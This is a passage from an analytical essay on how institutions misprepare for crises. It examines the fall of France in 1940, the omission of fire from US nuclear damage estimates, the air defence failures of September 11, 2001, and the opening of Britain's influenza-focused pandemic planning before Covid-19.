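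Kier also doubts that the First World War taught the army to stay on the defensive, because generals who had fought in it disagreed throughout the 1920s. Marshal Pétain wanted a continuous fortified frontier. Marshal Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, compared this to the Great Wall of China and thought it would lead to defeat. He and others wanted forts that could serve as bases for an attack.

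In Kier's view, conscription ended the argument. In 1928 the left and its allies cut military service to one year, fearing that soldiers who served longer would obey their officers against the Republic. French generals were convinced that one-year conscripts could only defend. The same belief had already misled them before 1914, when they dismissed intelligence reports that Germany would use its reservists in the front line, and so underestimated the attacking army by at least 680,000 men.

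Kier's account of why the French army went over to the defensive is the most convincing, but it doesn't explain why the doctrine lasted. Doughty notes that France returned to two-year service in 1935, yet the army's new manual of 1936 kept the old doctrine. Officers may have been used to it by then, but if so, routine explains more about 1940 than conscription does. A defensive strategy also doesn't explain why the army was slow, since an army can defend with radios and mobile reserves. Douglas Porch raised a different objection in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, a review of Kier's later book. He argued that France and Britain had failed to carry out their doctrines effectively, and that the doctrines themselves were not the problem.

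*Strange Victory* (May, 2000) argues that the German forces were measurably inferior, even in tanks, and that Germany's own top commanders thought the attack was unlikely to succeed. Their first plan sent the main force into central Belgium, where Gamelin expected it. In January 1940 the Belgians obtained papers describing that plan. Gamelin became even more certain that he was right, but the Germans changed the plan. French intelligence had evidence pointing to an attack through the Ardennes, but it had no staff whose job was to put that evidence together and pass it on.

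Where the Germans did what the French expected, the French fought well. Their tanks briefly had the advantage over a German force at Hannut in Belgium on May 13, and The Strategy Bridge describes the fighting at nearby Gembloux on May 15 and 16 as a French tactical victory. But a reviewer of May's book in The New York Review of Books thought a French victory in the campaign would have required too many "ifs". The German tanks at Hannut were mostly light, and even after a success in Belgium the French would have had no reserve and poor communications. The reviewer also asked why France had so many bad generals, which bad luck can't explain.

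May's explanation works best for the days before the breakthrough, and Doughty's for the days after it. Gamelin chose to send his reserve to Breda, although the doctrine did not require this and his deputy, General Alphonse Georges, objected. Guarding the Ardennes lightly was reasonable as long as the Germans meant to attack through central Belgium. Missing information and poor priorities explain less after May 13. The French soon knew roughly where the danger was, but their procedures for moving guns, tanks and orders were too slow to deal with it.

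### The same war, different lessons

Learning from the last war does not by itself explain the French army's mistake, because the German army did the same. In late 1919 its chief, General Hans von Seeckt, assigned more than 400 officers to study the war. They examined many of the same battles as the French, and concluded that surprise, speed and quick decisions by junior commanders could get armies moving again. Germany's situation encouraged this conclusion. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it only 100,000 soldiers, far too few to hold a continuous front. The Germans also had no winning method to protect, whereas the French were in something like the competency trap that Levitt and March describe.

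German officers were not especially open-minded, though. Heinz Guderian's colleagues were sceptical of his 1937 book on tank warfare, and most of the divisions that invaded France still relied on horses. Few officers questioned the belief that winning battles could make up for their enemies' far greater resources. Germany had lost one war on that assumption and would lose another, so in strategy its generals were also refighting the last war. They were better at checking their tactics. After the army beat Poland, its headquarters asked units for frank reports on what had gone wrong, then spent the winter retraining the troops who had done badly.

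The US Navy developed aircraft carriers in peacetime. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen uses this case to argue, against Posen, that a military service can reform itself without suffering a defeat or being forced to by civilians. Officers at the Naval War College spent years refighting Jutland, the great battleship action of 1916, but in the 1920s they also played war games with carriers that the navy did not yet have. The games suggested that a carrier should launch as many planes as possible at once, because whichever side struck first could put the other's flight deck out of action.

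Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925. He drilled the crew of the *Langley*, the first American carrier, until it could operate about 40 planes, more than twice as many as before. In a 1929 exercise, planes from the *Saratoga* made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal.

Rosen considers promotion the most important factor. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921, worked to give pilots a route to senior rank, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for naval aviators. A young officer could therefore support the new weapon without ruining his career, whereas de Gaulle nearly ruined his. The comparison is a little unfair to France, which bordered a hostile country, while an ocean separated the United States from its rivals. Many American admirals also still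 expected battleships to decide the next war until the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

All three services learned from the First World War, but they differed in how they drew their lessons, how they tested them, and what their leaders did when a test went badly. These differences explain the French army's failure in 1940 better than the idea that it was "fighting the last war." The army ran at least one good test. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat held a map exercise in which a German force attacked through the Ardennes. He estimated that it could reach the Meuse in 60 hours, slightly longer than the Germans took in May 1940. Gamelin complained that Prételat had assumed the worst, and the sector remained weak.

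## Fire damage in US nuclear war planning

For decades, US war planners calculated the blast damage to each target but left out the fire damage, although fires from a large weapon could reach further than its blast. When American engineers tested nuclear weapons on houses in the Nevada desert in the 1950s, they took steps to keep the houses from catching fire because they wanted to measure the effects of the blast.

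Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2003) examines why professional, well-funded organizations left fire damage out of their calculations for so long. No battle exposed this mistake, as one had exposed France's, and few outsiders ever saw the method of calculation that contained it.

### What a large weapon does

A nuclear explosion sends out a blast wave, which is a sharp rise in air pressure followed by violent wind. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the pressure above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). Before the blast arrives, the fireball gives off a flash of light and heat, or thermal radiation, that ignites paper, curtains and furniture facing it. The blast then starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and overturning stoves. If enough fires start at once over a large area, the hot air above them rises and pulls in air from all sides. This wind fans the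 separate fires until they merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, in which the air can be hotter than boiling water.

Bigger weapons are better fire-starters, for a reason that Postol (1986) explains in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*. Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield, W. Heat spreads out over the surface of a sphere, so its reach grows with the square root, less whatever the air absorbs:

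blast range ∝ W^(1/3), heat range ∝ W^(1/2)

Postol put the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at 12.5 kilotons, equal to 12,500 tons of TNT. A one-megaton weapon has 80 times that yield. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so the distance for 5 psi, enough to wreck a wooden house, increases about 4.3 times, from 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres. In perfectly clear air, the distance for a given dose of heat grows with the square root of the yield, so it increases almost nine times.

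| Weapon and distance | Overpressure | Heat per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb, 1.5 km | 5 psi | 12 to 13 calories |
| One megaton, 6.5 km | 5 psi | about 45 calories |
| One megaton, 12 km | 2 psi | 10 calories |

Ten calories per square centimetre will ignite curtains and light fabrics. In good visibility, this happens as far as 12 kilometres from the explosion, and Postol took that distance as the possible edge of a mass fire. The fire would then cover about 450 square kilometres, 3.4 times the area of the 5 psi circle, which is about 133 square kilometres.

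To destroy everything within 12 kilometres of a city centre, a planner would need one weapon if fire damage counts, but seven if only a blast of 5 psi counts. Seven is the smallest number of circles with a 6.5-kilometre radius that can cover the area. Real war plans list particular installations, so counting fire would usually save fewer weapons, and fire does little to a missile silo. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage from modern weapons.

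Estimates of how many people would die also depend on the method. Postol imagined one-megaton weapons exploding over the centres of the 100 largest American cities. The standard method, which took casualty rates from Hiroshima and scaled them by overpressure, gave 14 to 15 million deaths. When he assumed instead that fire would kill everyone within 9.5 to 13 kilometres, he got 36 to 56 million. The Hiroshima rates included many deaths from burns, but the standard method scaled them as if heat spread in the same way as blast.

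### How reliable the fire estimates are

Postol repeatedly described the radius of the fire as highly uncertain. Fog or cloud below the explosion would reduce it, while snow on the ground could reflect the heat and extend it to 15 kilometres or more. The effects closer to the explosion were less uncertain. At 6.5 kilometres, the limit of the 5 psi circle, the heat would ignite almost any household material in direct view of the fireball. The fire radius would have to be about 7 kilometres, rather than his lowest estimate of 9.5, for his estimate of deaths to fall to the official one.

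The physicist Peter Zimmerman criticized Eden's choice of example in a 2005 review, also titled *Whole World on Fire*. Her book opens with a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon and starting a mass fire over 40 to 65 square miles. A planner would normally choose a greater height, because the blast wave then reflects off the ground and reinforces itself over a wider area. The lower height therefore makes fire look more important relative to blast. In a letter printed in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), Zimmerman calculated that a fair comparison with Hiroshima required a height of about 5,000 feet.

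He was right about the example, but the general result doesn't depend on it. Postol's casualty calculation used a detonation height equivalent to Hiroshima's. *What would happen if an 800-kiloton nuclear warhead detonated above midtown Manhattan?* (Starr, Eden and Postol, 2015) uses a height that would maximize blast damage. It still estimates that the fire would reach five to seven miles, while at a little over five miles the blast would do little structural damage to heavy buildings.

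Zimmerman also argued that blast destroyed a much larger area than fire at Hiroshima, and that the same is true of weapons of around 20 kilotons in general. But he accepted that very large weapons are mainly incendiaries. If so, the planners' method of counting only blast was a defensible approximation for the bombs of 1945 but became less accurate as weapons grew. Under the two scaling rules, an 80-fold increase in yield roughly doubles the reach of heat relative to that of blast, since 80^(1/6) is about 2.1.

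### From precision bombing to the damage handbook

Eden attributes the omission to the planners' organizational frame, their shared idea of what the problem was and how to solve it. Staff build a frame into "knowledge-laden organizational routines" (Eden's phrase, quoted in Cunningham's 2005 review, *Whole World on Fire*). A planner can look up a building in a damage handbook without repeating the physics behind the entry, and nothing prompts the planner to consider fire if the handbook leaves it out.

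In Eden's account, the "blast damage frame" goes back to the American doctrine of precision bombing in the 1930s. Airmen who hoped to destroy particular installations needed to know how explosives damage structures. The Second World War also gave them plenty of evidence about fire. The incendiary raid on Tokyo on March 9 and 10, 1945, killed about 84,000 people, at least as many as Postol's figure for Hiroshima. Fire-protection engineers had helped plan such raids. But after the war, the people who analysed bomb damage for the Air Force came from the precision-bombing tradition.

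Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* (2005) includes letters from two specialists who had worked on weapons effects for most of their careers. One of them, the physicist Harold Brode, recalled that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock played important roles in the early targeting work, and that no comparable fire experts took part. American survey teams in Hiroshima and Nagasaki recorded the fire damage in detail, but according to Brode, some team members were annoyed that it made the blast damage harder to assess.

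The other specialist, John Lewis, described what happened once nuclear tests began to replace the Japanese evidence. Engineers ran ignition experiments separately from blast experiments so that one effect would not confuse the measurement of the other. In the "Annie" test on March 17, 1953, they made the wooden House No. 1 highly fire-resistant before destroying it. Postol lists the precautions for such houses, which included white paint, metal blinds, asbestos-cement roof shingles, and no gas or electricity. This was good practice for measuring blast, but it meant that photographs and data from Nevada showed houses that fell down without burning.

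By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a Vulnerability Number system, which rated targets by their resistance to blast and predicted the damage with considerable accuracy. It also knew that nuclear weapons could start mass fires but thought that these involved too many unknowns to predict. It had a tested method for blast and nothing comparable for fire. Like the organizations in Allison's model, it therefore looked for improvements close to what it was already doing, and each refinement of the blast method made fire look less predictable by comparison.

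The US civil defence agency did fund research on fire. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of papers behind the book, lists a series of conferences for the agency's fire research contractors. The fifth was held in 1967 and the eleventh in 1973, and their subjects included fire spread, firebrands and the safety of shelters. The catalogue also lists an undated memorandum on urban fire spread from the Air Force's Physical Vulnerability Division. But the money came mainly from officials responsible for protecting American cities, and those choosing targets in the Soviet Union did not use the results in their calculations.

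### The warnings of 1960

In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, under the head of the Strategic Air Command, to write a single nuclear war plan for all the services. Several senior officials quickly noticed that its first plan left out fire damage. George Kistiakowsky, the President's science adviser, visited the planners in November and reported that they had used blast as their only measure of damage. He thought the result was "unnecessary and undesirable overkill." An assistant to Defense Secretary Thomas Gates passed on Gates's concern that counting only blast might be making weapons requirements unrealistically high. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, told his officers it was "certain that there will be many firestorms."

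Eisenhower said that Kistiakowsky's briefing "frightened the devil out of me", but he had only two months left in office, and Gates left with him. In June 1961 the planning staff answered the criticism in a study of damage criteria. They wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur" and cited Nagasaki as evidence, believing that no firestorm had followed the bomb there. Eden disputes this and cites Postol, who described Nagasaki as "Hiroshima in a fireplace" because the fire spread up a valley whose sides acted like a chimney.

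A lack of information is therefore a poor explanation for the planners' choice. Zimmerman himself notes that the physicist Hans Bethe published maps comparing the effects of small and very large weapons in *Scientific American* in 1950. Two years later, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm out to four miles. The planners had heard the objection from the highest levels of government and rejected it in writing.

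### Brode's attempt to add fire

Brode had spent his early career refining predictions of blast. From the late 1970s he tried to do the same for fire, in work paid for by the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon research body. In a 1983 report, he and Richard Small argued that useful predictions were possible despite weather and other uncertainties, because a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once. They thought these predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions." Brode later fitted fire into the existing Vulnerability Numbers, with 288 worked examples, so that planners could have used the fire predictions without learning a new system.

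The planners kept putting off a decision. As Zimmerman summarizes Eden's evidence, they asked for more work that would take "probably another year" and questioned whether the difference in damage justified the time and cost. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. He thought fire was unpredictable and that planners did not need to predict it. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. "Whatever you can get from fire just makes everything worse."

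The documents behind the cancellation were still classified when Burr wrote in 2004, and Cunningham notes that Eden sometimes relies heavily on a few central participants. One of them is Brode, who had reason to think well of his own method. The Pentagon seems to have become more interested in fire again in the late 1990s, but *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) still listed fire among the effects that traditional military assessments leave out.

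### Interests, caution and real uncertainty

The Air Force had an interest in a method that made each weapon look weaker. According to the summary printed with Eden's article *City on Fire* (2004), by ignoring fire, planners "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary." Some evidence fits this motive. In February 1957 Captain John Morse of the Atomic Energy Commission described a Pentagon study that found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all their effects. He wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. Burke's objections also fit his own interests, since he regarded the new planning staff as an Air Force bid for power.

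Eden nevertheless rejects organizational interests as the explanation. Brode and Lewis both denied that there was a conspiracy and said they would have known about one. Better evidence comes from people who had no stake in buying bombers. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, briefed the Secretary of State on nuclear war and measured the destruction by overpressure. Smith presumably got his figures from the military, so he was not an independent witness, but his briefing shows that people could adopt the method without sharing the motive. Interests may explain why the Air Force resisted correction after 1957, but not why engineers fireproofed the test houses, which they did to get cleaner data.

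Colley's remark about gravy suggests a more respectable reason. An officer who must guarantee that a target will be destroyed should count only the effects he can rely on, and extra damage doesn't harm his plan. This is cautious if the only danger is leaving a target standing, but reckless if a president wants to limit civilian deaths. Postol calculated that 101 one-megaton weapons aimed at American military industries would kill 25 to 37 million people once fire was included. The blast method predicted only 14 to 15 million deaths, even for an attack aimed at the cities themselves.

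The planners themselves said, with some justification, that fire was too uncertain. Frankel and colleagues note that blast calculations require less detail about a target and that engineers can scale blast up from small conventional explosions. Fire also depends on the weather and on what is inside the buildings. Zimmerman writes that nobody had reliable methods for computing mass fires before the 1980s, and that the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests ended large experiments.

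But leaving an uncertain effect out of a calculation amounts to estimating it at zero, and planners could rule out zero for a megaton weapon over a city. They could have used a low figure, such as a fire no wider than the 5 psi circle. The lack of methods before the 1980s doesn't weaken Eden's argument much either, because the targeting offices had not tried to develop any. Brode thought that fire predictions could have been included in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Even if he was too optimistic about the dates, he made substantial progress within a few years of getting funding.

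When an organization says it cannot estimate an effect, this may therefore reflect which research it has funded as well as how predictable the effect is. One check is to compare the effort spent studying the neglected effect with the effort spent on the one the organization can predict. This comparison won't always favour more research. Frankel and colleagues describe the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions, which can destroy electronics over a huge area and which surprised American scientists in 1962. The Pentagon spent the next two decades learning to protect its own equipment from the pulse. It also sponsored several attempts to predict the damage to particular enemy targets, but eventually classed that damage as a "bonus effect" too.

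## The air defence response on September 11, 2001

Unlike the American damage handbook, the American procedure for hijackings was tested in a real attack. On the morning of September 11, 2001, 19 men from the Islamist network al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Defense Department. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Almost 3,000 people died. Fighter aircraft did not intercept any of the four planes in the 109 minutes between the first takeover and the last crash.

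The most reliable account is the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry whose staff worked from control-room tapes, logs and radar data. The tapes showed that NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, did not hear about two of the hijackings in time to respond, although its officers had testified in May 2003 that they did.

### A procedure for hijackers who wanted to land

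The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control, had to ask the military for fighters through a long chain of requests. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* describes each step. The pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by entering the code 7500 into the transponder, which identifies the plane to radar. The controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters in Washington, where a hijack coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort. Officers at the Pentagon would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and NORAD would send the order down to a fighter base. The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner, track it and help with any rescue.

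The officials who wrote this procedure assumed that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to consult, and that the hijackers would not want to crash. Past cases supported these assumptions. *The First 109 Minutes* (Jones, 2011), an Air Force history, reports that in the overwhelming majority of earlier hijackings, the pilots stayed at the controls under threat and kept talking to the ground. But few people had used the procedure recently. The FAA and the military had last handled a hijacking together in 1993.

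NORAD's officers were used to looking outward for Soviet bombers. NORAD had about 1,200 interceptors in 1960 but 14 on alert in 2001, at seven bases. The reduction was deliberate. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised cutting the force in 1993 because the Soviet threat had shrunk. The sector that covered all four hijackings had two fighters on alert at Otis, in Massachusetts, and two at Langley, in Virginia.

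### Where the time went

| Flight | Probable takeover | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | Military hears | Crash | Warning before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, North Tower | Nine minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, South Tower | None |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | By 9:21 | 9:34, as a missing plane | 9:37, Pentagon | Under four minutes, with no mention of a hijacking |
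| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

The chain of requests did the most harm in the case of United 93. FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later the control centre in Cleveland, which was still tracking the plane, asked whether anyone had called for fighters and offered to contact a nearby base. The FAA's national command centre at Herndon, Virginia, replied that people much higher up had to decide. At 9:49 Herndon raised the question with headquarters, where an official answered, "Oh, God, I don't know." When the plane crashed 14 minutes later, headquarters had still not asked for help. The procedure explains why Cleveland did not call the base, but not why headquarters failed to make the request, which was its job.

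Routine also delayed the response to American 11. When the crew stopped answering at 8:14, the controller in Boston and his supervisor treated the flight as a "no radio" case, which was far more common than a hijacking. The controller realised the plane had been hijacked at about 8:25, when he heard a hijacker on the radio telling the passengers not to move. The hijacker had probably meant to use the cabin loudspeakers. American Airlines already knew more than the FAA, because a flight attendant, Betty Ong, had called one of its offices at 8:19 and reported a stabbing and a probable hijacking. The airline's operations centre did not contact the Boston controllers until 8:29.

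The main problem with American 77 was missing information. Its hijackers switched off the transponder at 8:56, and for the next eight minutes the radar software and poor coverage kept the plane off the screens in Indianapolis. Nobody had told the controllers there about the other hijackings, so they concluded that the plane had suffered a major failure and crashed. They asked an Air Force rescue unit to look for the wreck. When the plane reappeared on their screens at 9:05, it was flying east, but they were looking for it to the west, along its planned route. It flew towards Washington unnoticed for 36 minutes.

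Some delays came from simple mistakes. At 8:55 a manager in New York tried to report the hijacking of United 175 to regional managers, but they refused to be interrupted because they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, 35 minutes after it had hit the North Tower. The Commission never found out who started this report. Fighters took off from Langley in response, but they flew east over the ocean, partly because the pilots misunderstood a standard flight plan meant to get them away from the base quickly. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Nobody had told the pilots why they were flying, and the lead pilot later said, "I reverted to the Russian threat." When he saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a cruise missile fired from the sea.

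Faster requests would probably not have saved the North Tower. The first fighters took off from Otis fifteen minutes after Boston called the military. If Boston had called at 8:25, they would have left at about 8:40 and would have had to average nearly 1,400 miles an hour over the 153 miles to New York to arrive in time. Even if they had, the procedure provided only for following the airliner. An early request would have mattered more for United 93. The Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, so a call at 9:34 would have given the military about 40 minutes to prepare.

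### Improvisation

Much of what went well that morning was done outside standard procedures. Flight attendants were trained to communicate with the cockpit crew during a hijacking, but Ong and a colleague called the airline instead. Managers in Boston skipped the chain of requests and called the military directly. Without that call, the military would have had no warning about American 11. When the sector commander asked General Larry Arnold for permission to launch, Arnold told him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." At 9:19 Ed Ballinger, a United Airlines dispatcher, acted on his own initiative and began warning his pilots to guard their cockpits. His message reached United 93 four minutes before the takeover, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it.

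At 9:25, the FAA command centre in Herndon stopped all take-offs nationwide while FAA executives were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42, its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, but it relied on landing aircraft, the routine controllers had practised most, and they soon landed about 4,500 without incident.

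No one had a standard procedure for shooting down an airliner. Vice President Dick Cheney authorised it some time after 10:10, and the order reached the air defence sector at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots over New York and Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Meanwhile the Secret Service, which protects the president, had arranged for Air National Guard fighters to take off from Andrews, a base near Washington. Their general let the pilots decide whether to shoot, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew these fighters were in the air.

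Improvising was also dangerous. At about 10:30, before the first Andrews fighter took off, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only a few miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to attack. The aircraft was a medical helicopter, and fighter pilots could have killed the people on board if that permission had reached them through the chain of command more quickly.

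### Suicide hijackings before 2001

Officials had imagined this kind of attack. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* lists several warnings. In 1995 a captured terrorist told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 American intelligence agencies received a report that a Libyan group wanted to crash an aircraft into the World Trade Center, but could not confirm it. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office named a "suicide hijacking operation" as one possible al-Qaeda plan. Judging it by the aims of earlier hijackings, the office's analysts thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

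In the two years before the attacks, NORAD held regional drills in which hijackers used airliners as weapons, and one imaginary target was the World Trade Center, according to a newspaper report reprinted by OODA Loop. NORAD's spokesmen pointed out in The Week's *Eerie drills* that the fictional hijackers took off from abroad. Planners therefore expected to have time to identify the plane and launch fighters, so the drills did not challenge that part of the procedure. Planners also dropped a proposal to have an airliner hit the Pentagon, which they considered unrealistic and a distraction from an exercise about war in Korea.

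A paper exercise in 1998 came closer to the September 11 attacks. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, asked officials what they would do if terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said that they could launch fighters from Langley but would need rules from the president on when to shoot, and that no mechanism existed for getting those rules. The problem was still unsolved on September 11, 2001, when fighters from Langley circled Washington without them.

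Airport security staff worked from a different precedent, the bomb in a suitcase. A computer system selected eight of the 19 hijackers for extra attention at check-in, and an airline employee picked out two more. Staff then took extra precautions with their checked bags, in most cases holding them back until the passenger had boarded. This can stop a bomber who checks a suitcase and doesn't board, but not a passenger who is willing to die. In 1996, after a TWA airliner crashed, a commission under Vice President Al Gore reviewed aviation security. It also concentrated on bombs and did not mention suicide hijackings.

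Clarke doubted that one more warning would have stood out among the tens of thousands that agencies received. The more serious gap was that nobody was responsible for changing procedures to address such a scenario. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats, and NORAD did not search the available intelligence to make a case for watching domestic flights.

### Imagination or organization

The Commission found failures of "imagination, policy, capabilities, and management". The best known of these, the failure of imagination, was partly a failure to use an existing method. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. They worked out how an enemy might strike, chose signs to watch for, collected information on those signs and prepared defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied this method to aircraft. The Commission thought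 that if it had, analysts would soon have seen that terrorists needed a suicidal pilot able to fly a large jet, and flight training would have been an obvious sign to watch for. In August 2001 CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested in Minnesota, but it had no effect on their warnings.

Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, puts more of the blame on the organizations themselves. She argues that the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to the end of the Cold War because of their cultures, promotion incentives and fragmented structure. Her first example is Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of American 77. By January 2000 the CIA knew his full name and that he had a U.S. visa, but it did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001. CIA officers had spent decades tracking Soviet officials and had never been in the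 habit of keeping foreign terrorists out of the country. One of them told investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the agency's special bin Laden unit to do so.

Her figures also help to separate organizational habit from leaders' choices. The FBI made terrorism its formal priority in 1998, but only 6 per cent of its staff worked on it in September 2001. CIA director George Tenet declared war on al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in a December 1998 memo, but the agency's main counterterrorism unit had only five analysts assigned to bin Laden on the day of the attacks. These leaders had correctly identified the danger, but their agencies kept working much as before.

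Others thought more determined leaders would have made the difference. Clarke contrasted the summer of 2001 with December 1999, when President Clinton's advisers met daily about terrorism and the authorities stopped a plot to bomb Los Angeles airport. Zegart replies that a customs inspector, Diana Dean, caught the bomber because he seemed nervous, and that Dean's agency was not on heightened alert. This weakens Clarke's example, though one lucky arrest can't show that high-level attention never helps. In her own theory, Zegart gives equal weight to routine, the interests of politicians and officials, and a system of government that makes reform hard.

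Responsible Statecraft (2021) defends the CIA, which set up its bin Laden unit early and without outside pressure. By early 2001 the intelligence agencies had told Congress that bin Laden's group was the country's main security threat. It argues that the agencies succeeded strategically and failed only to uncover the particular plot. This defence is fair to the analysts but does not explain the watch list.

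### The problem of hindsight

All of these accounts focus on a few warnings out of many, chosen by people who already knew the outcome. Gladwell (2003), in *Connecting the Dots*, criticized the search for missed clues for this reason, and used the term "creeping determinism" for the feeling that an event was bound to happen.

Zegart uses only what people wrote before the attacks. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming American intelligence. Agencies and legislators fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268. Most of the 340 concerned the same few organizational weaknesses that investigators found again after 2001.

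This shows that the weaknesses were visible, but not that fixing them would have stopped the plot. Falkenrath, a former White House official, made the same point about the four failures the Commission identified in his review, *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004). The Commission doubted that putting al-Mihdhar on a watch list would have been enough, since al-Qaeda carried on when the authorities refused entry to some of its men. This objection applies less to Clarke's 1998 exercise, which exposed a particular gap in air defence that officials could have closed without predicting who would attack or when.

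### Preparing for terrorism and for everything else

The FAA and NORAD corrected the procedure quickly. Jones counts faster recognition of hijackings and better communication between the two organizations among the government's main achievements after the attacks. Air Force pilots now had to prepare to shoot down an airliner. NORAD had planned a drill involving two hijacked jets before September 11. It went ahead with the drill, and a spokesman told the Associated Press that the attacks had helped officials refine it.

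Some corrections created new risks. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind such a door and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A similar danger had been in the news before airlines changed the doors. The most plausible explanation for the loss of an EgyptAir flight in 1999 was that one of its pilots had deliberately flown it into the sea.

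The same worry applies to whole agencies. According to Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, the judge Richard Posner argued that intelligence reforms might solve some problems while making others worse. Zegart later wrote, in the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, that agencies rebuilt to fight terrorism were facing new dangers from technology. The focus could be too narrow even within terrorism. Dahl argues in *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* that the Department of Homeland Security did not understand the rise of domestic terrorism until a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021.

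Hurricane Katrina is the most serious example. In 2003 the previously independent Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department drew up 15 standard scenarios for emergency planners, and 12 of them were attacks. On August 29, 2005, Katrina struck the Gulf coast and broke the flood defences of New Orleans. More than 1,000 people died, and many survivors waited days for food and transport. The national response plan allowed federal agencies to send help in a catastrophe before the states asked for it, but the department did not use this provision. Its officials thought the provision was meant for disasters that come without notice, such as terrorist attacks, and forecasters had been tracking Katrina for days.

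Other evidence counts against blaming the emphasis on terrorism for the poor response to Katrina. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and the mayor of New Orleans ordered a compulsory evacuation less than a day before Katrina arrived. Officials were also still preparing for hurricanes in 2004, when FEMA paid for an exercise that simulated a storm flooding New Orleans, although a shortage of money delayed the follow-up work. The new priority probably took funds and attention away from such planning, but it did not harm every agency under it. The Coast Guard joined the same department in the same year as FEMA, and it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Its crews were doing their everyday work on a much larger scale, as the air traffic controllers had done in 2001.

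## Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

After September 2001, American emergency planners concentrated on terrorist attacks. British planners covered a wider range of emergencies, but their only pandemic scenario was for influenza. Covid-19, a coronavirus disease, reached Britain in January 2020. By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths linked to it.

The fullest account of Britain's preparations comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and sworn evidence. Its chair, the former judge Baroness Hallett, called 68 witnesses for its first report. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her evidence suggests that officials made two separate mistakes, planning for the wrong virus and planning to cope with a pandemic without trying to stop it.

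### One scenario for each danger

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, kept a classified list of emergencies that might strike Britain within five years. It also published a public version, the National Risk Register, whose 2026 edition covers AI. For each emergency, the responsible department wrote a "reasonable worst case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of the event, and estimated its likelihood and impact. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any emergency with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

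Using a single scenario had practical advantages. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* argued that local and central government needed the same assumptions to avoid confusion. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity" to plan for several pandemics.

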